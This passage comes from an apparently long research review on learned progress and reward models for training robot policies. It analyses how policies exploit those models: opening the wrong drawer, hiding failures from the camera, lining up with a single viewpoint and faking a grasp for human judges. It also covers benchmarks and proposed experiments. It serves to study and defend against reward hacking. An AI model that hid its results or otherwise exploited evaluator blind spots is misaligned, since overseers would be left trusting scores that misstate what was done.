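A simulator that can reset the upper drawer can also measure how far the middle one has opened, so a completion signal was already available for this task, and it worked as well as the re-rendered reward. The re-rendered reward would be more useful for a task where the program knows the position of every object but success is hard to define, such as arranging a table neatly, though this is untested. Luo and colleagues also prevented the exploit with a small success classifier trained on 384 rollouts with simulator labels. The classifier worked as well alone as when multiplied by Robometer's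 score, so Robometer added no measurable benefit.

### When two reward models share an error

RoboReward-8B made the same mistake as Robometer. On the starting policy's rollouts, it gave successes and wrong-object failures the same average score, 0.95. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to "open the top drawer", the model still scored rollouts that had opened the middle drawer slightly higher (4.91 out of 5, compared with 4.83).

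An ensemble of these two models would therefore offer little protection. Averaging their scores gives 0.78 for wrong-object failures and about 0.56 for all rollouts, so the check would still flag the combined reward. Penalising disagreement doesn't help either. For two scores, the average minus the standard deviation is the lower score. Robometer's average is lower than RoboReward's for every outcome. If its score is also lower on each rollout, the penalised ensemble would give the same reward as Robometer alone. These results follow from the published averages, and nobody has trained a policy on such an ensemble.

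The two models are largely not independent, since both were developed from the open model Qwen3-VL and *Robometer* lists all 45,072 of RoboReward's training examples among its own training data. But their common origins may not fully explain the error. Luo and colleagues point out that vision-language models in general have trouble with spatial descriptions such as "middle" and "upper", so a model from another family might make the same error.

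Their restricted training runs offer some evidence on this point because they included LIV, an older reward model with a different design. Robometer encouraged the wrong drawer in all five of its runs, while LIV did so in none of its six. In stacking, LIV encouraged the blue decoy in all four of its runs, while Robometer did so in none of its five. Errors can therefore differ between less closely related models. However, an ensemble needs members that recognise success as well as make different mistakes, and LIV didn't reliably raise success on the drawer task either.

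The same problem affects evaluation. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained language models against one automated judge and evaluated them with a panel of three from different model families, to depend less on any single judge. A robotics team could do the same, but if it had trained on Robometer and evaluated with RoboReward, RoboReward would have accepted the wrong drawer.

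### What would settle the question

The *CriticHack* paper appeared in October 2026, and no independent replication or published criticism seems to exist yet. Repeated runs, a matched control and measurements that don't depend on a learned judge support its central result well within its own setting. It is much less certain how often the same result occurs in other settings.

Both tasks gave the exploit a good chance to appear. The upper drawer started partly open, and the stacking policy had learned from demonstrations of stacking the decoy. Each starting policy made the error in at least 14% of attempts. In the reweighting formula, growth is proportional to the starting share, so the optimisation that raises wrong-object failures from 14% to 18% would raise them from 1% to only about 1.3%. Even in these tasks, the exploit appeared in only 11 of the 20 restricted runs.

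The policies were also small and trained for a single task. A general-purpose policy that follows instructions well might touch the wrong object less often. *Robometer* trained such a policy to put a bowl on a table, and the policy succeeded in 17 of 20 final trials, so at most three were wrong-object failures. This result is consistent with the reweighting formula. Once few low-scoring failures remain, wrong-object failures can continue to become more common only if they score higher than successes.

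Lee and colleagues found a correlation between accuracy and success, which is consistent with these findings. Success also rose in the drawer experiment, and a correlation with success doesn't show whether a particular kind of failure rose at the same time.

The easiest next step would be for teams that have already trained robots on learned rewards to sort the robots' remaining failures by type, before and after training. Twenty trials per policy would give only a rough answer, but they would show whether wrong-object failures are common outside one laboratory's tasks. A stronger test would train general-purpose policies on physical robots, with several runs per reward and a control group whose reward comes from people. A separate group would run the check first and publish its predictions. The test should include rewards that pass the check, and people should watch those policies for new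 behaviour, because the check is most likely to miss failures that nobody named in advance.

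## Do estimates follow the state of the task or the passage of time?

The drawer experiment shows that Robometer overrates one kind of mistake on one task. To find out how common such errors are, Liang and colleagues built RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark of 1,117 real-robot videos covering 52 tasks and five types of robot. They tested 27 models on it, including specialised reward models and general-purpose vision-language models. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures in the videos are ones that policies produce, not staged mistakes or edited successes.

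The published counts imply that the 1,117 videos come from fewer than 220 separate rollouts. Many videos show the same rollout as another video, but from a different camera or with a narrower instruction.

### A reference score that can fall

Under time labels, progress keeps rising even if the robot undoes its own work. Liang and colleagues instead labelled the *task state*, meaning which conditions of the task hold at a given moment:

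1. They divided each task into units, such as a certain object in a certain place, and set a rule for when each unit loses its credit. A placement that has to last loses its credit if the robot undoes it, while a required action keeps its credit after the robot moves on.
2. Annotators went through each rollout and marked completions, failed attempts and losses.
3. A program turned these marks into a score over time.

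In one rollout, a robot putting books back on a shelf has completed two of the task's four units when it knocks the shelf off the table. It then loses credit for both units, so the reference score drops to zero.

The program also gives some credit during an attempt and withdraws it if the attempt fails, so the reference can fall even when the robot had no achievement to lose.

### Motion without effect, broken constraints and lost achievements

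Liang and colleagues grouped the most revealing rollouts into suites. One covers outcomes that the camera hides, and the other three cover errors in plain view. For an example of each of these three, they plotted the scores of nine models:

- **Motion without effect.** A robot makes the motion of watering a plant, but no water reaches it. Six of the nine models kept their score the same or raised it.
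- **Broken constraints.** A robot puts a product into the wrong basket. Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, raised its score to full completion, and only VLAC-Cut ended near zero.
- **Lost achievements.** When the robot swept the shelf off the table, five models dropped to 0.05 or below. VLAC-Cut ended higher than before.

These are single rollouts, but they show that a model can handle one kind of error well and another badly.

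### Measuring whether scores fall

The main test compares directions. Wherever the reference score changes from one second to the next, the model's score should move the same way. There are 17,381 such changes, of which 1,702 are falls. *Precision* (P) is the share of a model's predicted falls that are real, and *recall* (R) is the share of real falls that it predicts. Their harmonic mean, F1, is high only if both are high:

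$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

When GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, received the frames of a video in sequence, it caught about 415 of the 1,702 falls (a recall of 0.244) with about 150 false alarms (a precision of 0.736), for a falling F1 of 0.366. VLAC-Cut caught about 456 falls, but with about 1,200 false alarms.

The table compares falling F1 with the linear version of value-order correlation (VOC) on successful rollouts. The first row is a control that outputs the fraction of the video that has elapsed and ignores the images:

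| Model | VOC | Falling precision | Falling recall | Falling F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock only | 1.000 | No falls predicted | 0 | 0 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.209 | 0.044 | 0.072 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.181 | 0.263 | 0.214 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.915 | 0.172 | 0.472 | 0.252 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.695 | 0.276 | 0.268 | 0.272 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, frames in sequence | 0.898 | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.366 |

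The clock has a perfect VOC but never predicts a fall. RoboReward is similar, with one of the highest VOCs and the lowest falling F1 among the specialised models. VLAC-Cut has the highest falling F1 of the specialised models that receive a single camera view, but a lower VOC than the others in the table.

These F1 values are low even compared with a trivial strategy. Calling every change a fall would have a precision of 0.098 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.178. Five of the 18 specialised single-view models score lower.

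RoboReward's result is partly due to its design. Its five grades are meant for finished attempts and are too coarse to register most changes. Its score stayed the same in 73% of those changes.

Most of the other specialised models' estimates don't simply rise with time either. The median specialised model predicts a fall in a quarter of the cases where the task is advancing. To test the influence of time more directly, Liang and colleagues examined the 131 rollouts in which the task state fell at some point or ended short of completion. For 17 of the 27 models, scores correlated more strongly with elapsed time than with the task state on most of these rollouts. But the differences between the two correlations were small, with a median of at most 0.05 for every model.

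Some scores seem to follow the robot's actions instead. In 922 cases, the robot completed an action that left the task state unchanged. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash predicted a rise 9 to 10 percentage points more often in these cases than when nothing relevant happened.

### How much depends on the test

The direction test comes from *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026), a toolkit for assessing rollouts. Its own benchmark contains 2,244 labelled intervals from 700 rollouts. The best F1 on that benchmark for detecting falling progress was 0.63, compared with 0.92 for rising progress. Robometer scored 0.50 for falling progress, more than twice its 0.214 on RRM-Bench-1K.

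The two benchmarks use different videos, and the toolkit's test is also more lenient. It averages continuous scores over five frames and ignores the first two and last two steps of each interval, where the direction is hardest to judge. Liang and colleagues score every change without smoothing. A falling F1 is therefore meaningful only alongside its test procedure. (Yuheng Ji, who led the toolkit project, is also an author of Robo-Dopamine, the highest-scoring model in it.)

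Both benchmarks find that losses of progress are harder to recognise than gains. *RoboValue* (2026), a benchmark of simulated and real tasks, also finds that scores can track forward progress accurately but reflect setbacks poorly.

### Why a wrong placement is harder to detect than a drop

The 1,702 falls in RRM-Bench-1K have very different causes:

| Cause | Falls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| End of a failed attempt | 863 | 51% |
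| Drop or failed release | 704 | 41% |
| Loss of an achieved condition | 66 | 4% |
| Placement at a wrong destination | 54 | 3% |
| Action completed without its effect | 15 | 1% |

Failed attempts and drops make up 92% of the total, so a model could miss every wrong placement and lost achievement with little effect on its falling F1. Robometer's wrong-drawer errors were similarly hard to see in its overall accuracy.

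Liang and colleagues compare a model's recall for each cause of falls in task progress with how often it predicts a fall overall, because a model that predicted falls at random 40% of the time would catch about 40% of the falls from each cause. For drops and failed releases, the general-purpose models exceeded their overall rate by 10 to 36 percentage points. For wrong placements, none of them exceeded it by more than 4 points. Robometer exceeded its overall rate by 19 points for wrong placements, but no specialised model caught more than half of them.

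A drop looks like a setback in almost any task, because the object leaves the gripper and ends up somewhere it shouldn't be. But when a robot puts a product into the wrong basket, the reach, grasp and release all look successful. The only evidence of failure is that the basket in the image doesn't match the one in the instruction.

Another experiment changed only the instruction. In each of 322 comparisons, the robot had finished a narrower task, such as handling one of several objects, but not the full task. A model that uses the instruction should score the same moment higher when given the narrower task. General-purpose models that received frames in sequence did so in 68 to 90% of comparisons, VLAC-Cut in 39%, and the Robo-Dopamine models in 29 to 38%. Similarly, in the drawer experiment, Robometer's scores hardly changed when the instruction named another drawer.

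Lost achievements were easier to detect than wrong placements. Robometer detected 55% of lost achievements, 40 percentage points above its overall rate. VLAC-Cut detected 15%, although its falling F1 was higher than Robometer's. But all 66 lost achievements came from seven rollouts, so one or two unusual scenes could change the ranking.

### Two frames or the whole video

Liang and colleagues queried the general-purpose models in two ways. A pair query shows two frames, one second apart, and asks whether the later one is closer to completion or further from it. A sequence query shows all the frames in order and asks for a score from 0 to 100 for each. The results for falling progress were:

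| Model | Pair: precision | Pair: recall | Pair: F1 | Sequence: precision | Sequence: recall | Sequence: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.326 | 0.355 | 0.340 | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.366 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.264 | 0.331 | 0.294 | 0.697 | 0.237 | 0.354 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.287 | 0.384 | 0.329 | 0.688 | 0.196 | 0.305 |

All seven general-purpose models had higher precision and lower recall with sequence queries than with pair queries. The answer format explains at least part of this. A pair query forces a choice between forward and backward, so a small visual difference can lead a model to report a drop in progress that didn't happen. In a sequence query, a model can repeat the previous score, which the test counts as a miss if progress changed. The models did this for 16 to 61% of the changes.

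The correct progress estimate can also depend on earlier frames. If a robot lifts a block out of a box, two frames can't show whether it is undoing a finished placement or clearing the box as instructed. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* tested such cases. Robometer, which receives several frames together, recognised 90.1% of the cases where progress fell, compared with 40.8% for a version of Robo-Dopamine that compares pairs of frames. This supports giving the model more context, although the two models also differ in their training data and labels.

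A sequence query shows the estimator the whole video, so the score for second 10 can depend on what happens at second 15. A program can compute these scores only after a rollout ends, so they can't serve as rewards while the robot is still moving.

### Ranking whole rollouts

The best models were much better at ranking finished rollouts than at following changes within them. On 28 tasks whose rollouts differed in how much the robot completed, Liang and colleagues checked how often each model gave its highest final score to the most complete rollout. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 85% of tasks and Flora-Rewarder in 75%, compared with 44% for a random choice. TOPReward, which uses the probability that a vision-language model assigns to a particular answer, did worse than chance at 38%.

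Filtering also worked when Liang and colleagues kept the top-scoring tenth of all rollouts. Full successes made up 100% of the rollouts selected by Robometer's scores, 93% of those selected by RoboReward's, and 47% of a random selection. RoboReward did this well even though it detected falls poorly. The top tenth contains at most about 20 rollouts. It also mixes tasks, so a model could gain by scoring easy tasks higher than hard ones, but this can't affect the comparisons within tasks.

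These results support using the best final scores to choose among a few candidates or to filter data once. They don't show that the scores would stay reliable if a policy trained on them, because none of the policies in these rollouts had trained against the tested models.

### Test sets without setbacks

A test set can hide an estimator's failure to register lost progress if it leaves out rollouts where progress is lost. *SRPO* presents a training method that gives failed rollouts credit for resembling successful ones, along with a benchmark for progress rewards containing 700 successful rollouts and 300 failures. The benchmark's creators hand-picked successes with roughly linear progress and excluded cases such as a robot dropping an object and having to retrieve it.

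One of the benchmark's five metrics is the correlation between scores and frame numbers, and another is the percentage of steps on which the score rises. A score that rose steadily with elapsed time would be perfect on both. SRPO's own reward averaged 0.989 on the first and 97.8% on the second across five real-robot tasks. The other three metrics measure how well final scores separate successes from failures, which a time-based score can't do if it ends every rollout at 1. None of the five tests whether a score falls when a robot loses progress.

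*SRPO*'s scoring method may also favour a steady rise. For a successful rollout, it compares a growing portion of the video with the complete video and gives the closest portion a score of 1. A longer portion contains more of the complete video, so its distance from the complete video will tend to shrink whatever the robot does. A failed rollout is instead compared with a set of successful ones. If the benchmark uses this procedure, some of the separation between successes and failures could come from scoring them differently.

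The benchmark results provide very little evidence about setbacks, but that doesn't mean SRPO's policies exploit the reward. In SRPO's simulated training, successful rollouts earn 1 and failed ones at most 0.8, so an error in the progress score can't rank a failure above a success.

### From scoring errors to exploits

RRM-Bench-1K measures errors on existing rollouts and trains no policy. It can therefore reveal errors that a policy could exploit, but not whether a policy would exploit them.

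If a model's score doesn't drop when the shelf falls, the robot keeps credit for books that are no longer on it. If the robot is rewarded for changes in the score, it could then gain by losing progress and regaining it. A reward given only at the last frame is affected only if the final score is still too high.

The direction test also does not measure how far a score moves. A model passes if it lowers its score from 0.50 to 0.49 when the shelf falls, even though the robot keeps 98% of its credit. A model that lowers its score to zero one second late fails, although that error would do little harm in training. Consistent errors are also more harmful than random ones, because a policy can learn to rely on a fall that the model misses every time, while random misses mostly add noise.

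Falling F1 would not have predicted the exploit in the drawer experiment, because the main reward there came from the last frame and opening the wrong drawer involves no loss of earlier progress. The more relevant result is how often a failure gets a final score at least as high as the typical success on the same task. Among 34 failures with ineffective actions or broken constraints, the rate was 9% for Robometer, one of the lowest. It was 50% for VLAC-Cut and 72% for VLAC-8B, a related model.

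Yet Luo and colleagues' policies exploited Robometer. In the benchmark's wrong-basket failures, the baskets may be easier to tell apart than two drawers in the same cabinet, and 34 failures can't cover every possible confusion. A good average therefore doesn't show that a reward is safe for a particular task. Falling F1 seems most suited to predicting one exploit, looping to regain lost progress, but that exploit hasn't been documented with a learned progress score.

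### Implications for failure data and labels

VLAC-Cut has the highest falling F1 among the specialised single-view models, which is consistent with the case for training on failures. But it does poorly on lost achievements, which adds to the evidence that training on one kind of failure doesn't automatically teach a model to recognise others. Liang and colleagues propose labelling failures by cause, with separate labels for broken constraints that the motion doesn't reveal. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* also calls for more real failures, but notes that it is often unclear how much progress a failed action has lost. The before-and-after comparisons in *Event2Reward* avoid this problem.

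More parameters alone don't seem to make a model much better at judging direction. Where Liang and colleagues tested two sizes of the same specialised model, the larger one was at most slightly better.

The results are weaker evidence about the effect of time labels. Robometer learned from time labels, and its scores followed time more closely than task state on 75% of the 131 rollouts with setbacks or incomplete tasks. But the same was true on about 70% for RoboReward, which learned from grades of the final state, so time labels can't be the only cause. For the newer Robo-Dopamine models, trained on signed changes, the share was 37 to 39%. These models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of their labels, and the benchmark doesn't include SARM, *Event2Reward*, ReTVL or PRIME. The controlled comparison in *Event2Reward*, where success rose only when the comparison loss was active,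 is better evidence that labels matter.

An experiment could test whether a low score on falling F1 leads to harm when a policy is optimised against the estimator. Researchers would train several versions of one estimator that rank finished rollouts equally well but differ in how many lost achievements they detect. They would train the same starting policy against each frozen version, on a simulated task where the robot can undo and redo its work, such as stacking blocks. The simulator would count how often the robot knocks down its own stack, and control runs would use the completion signal as the reward.

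Each version would need several runs that reward changes in the score and several that reward only the score at the last frame. If missed falls cause exploitation, policies rewarded for changes should knock down and rebuild the stack more often when the estimator misses more falls. With the last-frame reward, rebuilding should not increase the reward as long as the final scores are accurate.

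## Can a policy profit from what the camera does not show?

Even an estimator that detects every visible mistake could overrate a robot whose mistake is out of view. Many estimators receive images from a single camera, which flatten the scene and omit whatever the arm covers. If some failures look better from that camera than they are, training can make them more common, as it did with the wrong drawer.

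### One pixel, many positions

A camera records the direction that light comes from, but not how far it has travelled. All the points on one line of sight therefore fall on the same pixel. If a point is X to the side of the camera's axis and Z in front of the lens, its horizontal distance from the image centre, in pixels, is

$$u=f\,\frac{X}{Z}$$

where f depends on the lens and the resolution. For an image 256 pixels wide with a 54° field of view, f is about 250.

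Suppose a robot has to bring its gripper to a target 100 cm in front of the camera and 10 cm to the side:

| Gripper | X | Z | Distance from target | Distance in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the target | 10 cm | 100 cm | 0 cm | 0 pixels |
| Too far to the side | 12 cm | 100 cm | 2 cm | 5 pixels |
| Too close to the camera | 8 cm | 80 cm | 20 cm | 0 pixels |

An estimator that used only overlap in the image would score the 20 cm miss above the 2 cm miss. The image also contains clues to depth. A gripper 8 cm wide spans 20 pixels at the target's distance and 25 pixels when it is 80 cm from the camera, and its shadow falls in a different place. But training on successful demonstrations does little to teach an estimator these clues, because in those videos a gripper that overlaps the target in the image is nearly always at the target.

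Occlusion is a different problem because better use of the image can't solve it. When the arm blocks the view of a cup, the image contains no information about whether the gripper holds it. The estimator has to rely on what usually happens after such a movement, and in demonstrations the grasp usually succeeds.

A score can also change with the viewpoint, even when nothing is hidden. *AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan et al., 2026) fine-tuned Robometer to judge a cube-picking task and scored the same moments from different cameras. The standard deviation of the scores across cameras was 0.04 to 0.06. With a fixed camera, the policy can't choose the viewpoint that gives the highest score.

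### When the policy moves the camera

Many robots carry a camera on the wrist, so the policy moves the camera whenever it moves the arm. If the progress estimator's errors at ten viewpoints were independent, with a standard deviation of 0.05, a policy that could choose the highest-scoring viewpoint would add about 0.08 to its score on average. That gain is modest, but the policy also controls what is in the picture. It can turn the camera away from a cup that has tipped over, or fill the image with the object in its gripper so that the destination is hidden.

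A moving camera can also provide information that a fixed one can't. If the wrist camera shifts 5 cm sideways, a point 20 cm away moves about 62 pixels across the image, and a point 40 cm away moves only 31. An estimator that receives several frames and the camera's positions could calculate depth from this difference. But the policy controls whether the camera moves sideways, and if the reward is already high without that movement, it doesn't encourage the policy to make it.

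### The observed cases

The best-known case predates progress estimators. In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots from human feedback. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* explains that the agent's reward came from a neural network, called a reward predictor, trained on people's judgments of the agent's behaviour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its manipulator between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The developers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

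Here the human judges were misled, and the learned reward reproduced their mistake. This limits how much failure data can help. If annotators watch through the same camera that supplies the reward, they may label a false grasp as a success, and more such labels would only reinforce the error.

In a 2025 course project, Stanford students found a similar exploit when they used Gemma-3, a general-purpose vision-language model, to reward a simulated arm for bringing its gripper to a red target. Before training, they checked whether the reward rose as the gripper got closer. The correlation was 0.6 when the gripper and target lay in a plane parallel to the image, but −0.2 when they lay along the camera's line of sight.

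After training, more than 80% of the policy's attempts on 100 random targets ended in a narrow corridor along the camera's front axis, and only 7% of all attempts reached the target. The policy didn't need to search for a way to exploit the judge, because the reward trained it to line up the gripper with the target in two dimensions but gave no useful correction in the third.

The students then used a front view in half of the training environments and a side view in the other half. The corridor disappeared and the success rate rose to 41%. In 95% of attempts, the gripper ended within 0.12 units of the target, though success required ending within 0.05 units.

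This is unreviewed coursework on one task with few training runs, and it reports the original success rate as 7% in one place and 0% in another. The reward was also weak in general, with a correlation of only 0.1 at random positions, so some of the failures may be due to a lack of useful feedback. The clustering along the camera's axis is better evidence of an exploit than the failures are. Gemma-3's prompt included a few example images with rewards, but the model was not trained on robot demonstrations, so a progress estimator might behave differently.

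The evidence on occlusion also comes from experiments with general-purpose models. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiments, policies learned to hide objects from the camera, and GPT-5 or Gemini then incorrectly identified the objects as lifted.

No policy is reported to have learned to exploit depth or occlusion in the experiments described so far with specially trained progress estimators, and Liang and colleagues don't mention one in the main text of their survey. They expect a policy under optimisation to seek out motion without effect, broken constraints and lost achievements, but they don't list hidden views. The exploit has therefore been observed with human judges and general-purpose models, but is only expected with trained progress estimators.

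### What estimators do when the view gets worse

RRM-Bench-1K, by Liang and colleagues, tests whether trained estimators have the weakness that such a policy would exploit. Annotators labelled the camera view as showing enough to judge the task in 715 of the benchmark's 1,117 videos, part of the evidence in 374 and too little in 28.

For 347 of the videos with a reduced view, the benchmark also has a sufficient view of the same execution. Liang and colleagues scored both against the same task state, so only the camera differed. Their measure, Macro-F1, is the average of the F1 for rising progress and the F1 for falling progress:

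| Evaluator | Sufficient view | Reduced view |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.582 | 0.527 |
| RoboReward | 0.254 | 0.189 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.588 | 0.561 |
| SOLE-R1 | 0.494 | 0.498 |
| RynnValue-8B, which predicts the time remaining | 0.570 | 0.441 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, frames in sequence | 0.559 | 0.491 |

Accuracy fell for 24 of 26 evaluators, and by at least 0.04 for 15 of them. All but six of the reduced views still showed part of the evidence, so the test mostly measures the effect of seeing the evidence poorly rather than not seeing it at all.

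Liang and colleagues examined missing views separately, using 22 videos that show no evidence of the task. Given pairs of frames to compare, six of the seven general-purpose models indicated progress in 55 to 99% of cases. Pair queries force a choice, which explains some of this because 55% is close to chance, but a model with a rate of 99% is indicating progress by default. With sequence queries, the same models' scores stayed nearly constant, as they should.

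The trained estimators VLAC-Cut, SOLE-R1 and Flora-Rewarder were not given a forced choice, yet their scores rose in 60 to 66% of cases. Those rises can't reflect visible changes in the task, so they probably come from elapsed time or the motion of the arm. If changes in the score are used as the reward, a policy could be rewarded for continuing to move out of sight. The sample is small, with 194 one-second changes.

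Every evaluator in the study had to return a score or a direction for each query, with no option to mark the evidence as insufficient.

### When hiding the result pays

Hiding part of a task from the camera can make a progress estimator less accurate without raising the reward. In one successful execution, the robot put an object down outside the wrist camera's view, and most of the models that Liang and colleagues plotted gave the execution a far lower final score from that camera than from the front camera. A policy trained on the wrist-camera scores would get less reward for finishing the task out of view.

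Whether a policy gains reward by hiding its results depends on how often it succeeds. Suppose the estimator gives 0.9 to a visible success, 0.3 to a visible failure and 0.5 to any attempt whose result is hidden. If the policy succeeds with probability q, its average reward is 0.3 + 0.6q when it shows the result, so hiding the result gives a higher reward when q is below one third.

The incentive is therefore strongest early in training, when most attempts fail. It can also persist, because hidden attempts earn 0.5 whether or not they succeed, so the policy learns nothing about the task from them. A policy that starts hiding its results at a success rate of 20% might never succeed often enough for showing them to earn more. This follows from the assumed scores, and nobody has tested it with a trained estimator.

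### Adding cameras

A camera to the side of the robot would show the 20 cm gap in the first example as about 50 pixels. Lines of sight from two cameras cross at only one point, so a gripper that overlaps the target in both images has to be close to it. A second camera may also show what the arm hides from the first.

The benefit depends on how the estimator combines the images. Suppose the 20 cm miss scores 0.9 from the front camera and 0.3 from the side camera, for an average of 0.6. If an ordinary miss scores 0.3 from both cameras, a policy still gains 0.3 by lining up with the front camera. Taking the lower of the two scores removes that gain, but it also lowers the score of a real success whenever something blocks one of the cameras.

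Averaging scores across cameras can give a worse result than using the best camera alone. When Tu and colleagues tested the original Robometer on picking up a cube, its scores from the best camera had a correlation of 0.788 with the reference. Averaging them with scores from the worst camera reduced the correlation to 0.434.

An alternative is to give the estimator all the images at once. Liang and colleagues tested this on videos recorded by three cameras. Macro-F1 rose by 0.07 to 0.10 for four versions of Robo-Dopamine and by 0.05 for SOLE-R1, which used two of the cameras. Adding other cameras to a reduced main view gave better results than using a sufficient view alone. Some of Robo-Dopamine's gain may be artificial, because its single-camera test repeated one image in three slots meant for different cameras.

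More images aren't always enough. Flora-Rewarder, which received the views tiled into one picture, didn't improve. GPT-6.1 Sol improved from 0.635 to 0.727 when comparing pairs of moments, and also beat a majority vote over its three separate judgments. But with frames in sequence, the vote did better than judging the views together for all four general-purpose models in that comparison. The estimators that accept several cameras also changed their judgments when a different camera filled the main slot.

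### Telling the estimator where the cameras are

Tu and colleagues built AnyviewMeter to combine camera views inside the model. They started from Robometer and adapted a separate copy to each task. The model receives frames from two cameras in one sequence and can pass information between frames taken at the same moment before it predicts progress.

The model also receives the line of sight for each patch of the image. Six numbers describe this line: its direction d, and its moment m = c × d, where c is the camera's position. For lines i and j, the quantity

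$$d_i\cdot m_j+m_i\cdot d_j$$

is zero only if the lines meet or are parallel. Any other value rules out that the two patches show the same point. A value of zero doesn't prove that they do, so the model still has to use the images.

This might help with stacking, because a cube behind another cube can look much like one on top of it. In simulation, a fine-tuned Robometer with one camera had an average error of 0.14 to 0.15 on this task. Averaging its scores from two cameras left the error about the same, while AnyviewMeter reduced it to about 0.046. Across four simulated tasks, AnyviewMeter's error was 41 to 69% lower than with averaging.

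Most of the improvement seems to come from processing the images together. On the cube-picking task, the average error was 0.106 with averaged scores, 0.039 with joint processing alone and 0.035 when the model also received the lines of sight. With one camera, the lines of sight lowered the error more, by 14 to 27%, but they can't reveal anything the arm hides.

On three real tasks with a fixed camera and a wrist camera, the error fell from 0.103 to 0.081. The videos were demonstrations with time-based labels and no failures, although the test included reversed and frozen clips. Each comparison rests on one training run, and the method needs accurate camera positions. Tu and colleagues haven't trained a policy on AnyviewMeter's scores, so its effect on exploits is unknown.

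### Changing the camera between attempts

The Stanford students' remedy scores each attempt from one randomly chosen camera, so it works with estimators that accept only a single view. The policy's average reward is the same as if the cameras' scores were averaged, so lining up with one of two cameras can still earn part of the undeserved reward. The remedy works best when the correct position scores highest from every camera, since only that position then earns the highest average.

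The policy's input also mustn't reveal which camera is used for scoring. If it includes the reward camera's images, the policy could learn a separate exploit for each viewpoint. On a physical robot, a program could record every attempt with several fixed cameras and pick one for scoring after the attempt ends, so the policy can't adapt to the choice.

### Letting the estimator decline to answer

In *ProgressLM*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate task progress from a demonstration, given as pictures or written steps, and a single image of the robot at work. The model outputs a percentage, or "N/A" if the image doesn't fit the demonstration. Most of the 14 existing vision-language models in their comparison still gave a percentage when no valid answer existed, while ProgressLM answered "N/A" much more reliably.

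Nobody has yet shown that ProgressLM can detect when evidence is hidden. Zhang and colleagues created the unanswerable cases by editing the demonstration or the image so that the two no longer matched. An image in which the arm covers the right cup still matches the demonstration, so ProgressLM might score it rather than mark it as unanswerable.

ProgressLM also mistakenly refused 11.7% of answerable cases when the image came from a different viewpoint than the demonstration, compared with 0.1% when the viewpoint was the same. A wrist camera changes viewpoint throughout an attempt, so mistaken refusals could be common with one.

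RARM's confidence check also withholds reward when the match with a demonstration is uncertain, but Liang and colleagues point out that nobody has tested it against what the camera shows. A detector trained on camera-evidence labels like those in RRM-Bench-1K would address the problem more directly.

Even a perfect detector would leave open what reward to give when the estimator declines to answer. Each simple rule has a drawback:

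- If the program keeps the last visible score, a robot that reaches 0.8 and then hides the cup keeps its 0.8 even if it drops the cup.
- If the program gives 0, the policy has a reason to stay visible, but it also loses reward for a correct grasp that briefly covers the object.
- If the program discards the attempt, training never penalises hidden failures.

If the reward is given only at the end, the robot could make a fixed movement away from the scene before the estimator scores the result. Brief occlusions during the task then need not affect the score, and the program could count a result that is still hidden as a failure. This wouldn't work for conditions that matter only during the task, such as carrying a cup without spilling.

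### Measuring the risk

A simulator is best for testing whether policies exploit what the camera does not show, because it records every object's position and can render views that the estimator never receives. Researchers could train the same starting policy against one frozen progress estimator, with the reward camera at the front in some runs and at the side in others. Control runs would use the completion signal as the reward instead.

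After training, they would measure how far each miss falls along the reward camera's line of sight and how far across it. If the policy exploits the depth that the camera does not show, the misses should spread mostly along the line of sight, and their direction should change when the camera is moved. If the misses instead come from how the arm moves, their direction should stay the same wherever the camera is placed.

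To measure occlusion, the simulator would count failures in which the decisive object is hidden from the reward camera when the estimator gives its score. More such failures than in the control runs would indicate that the policy had learned to hide them. Further runs with a wrist camera would show whether the problem gets worse when the policy controls the viewpoint, and runs with two cameras would show how much of it remains. Each camera arrangement would need several runs. In the drawer experiment, five runs per reward were enough to detect a difference of about nine percentage points.
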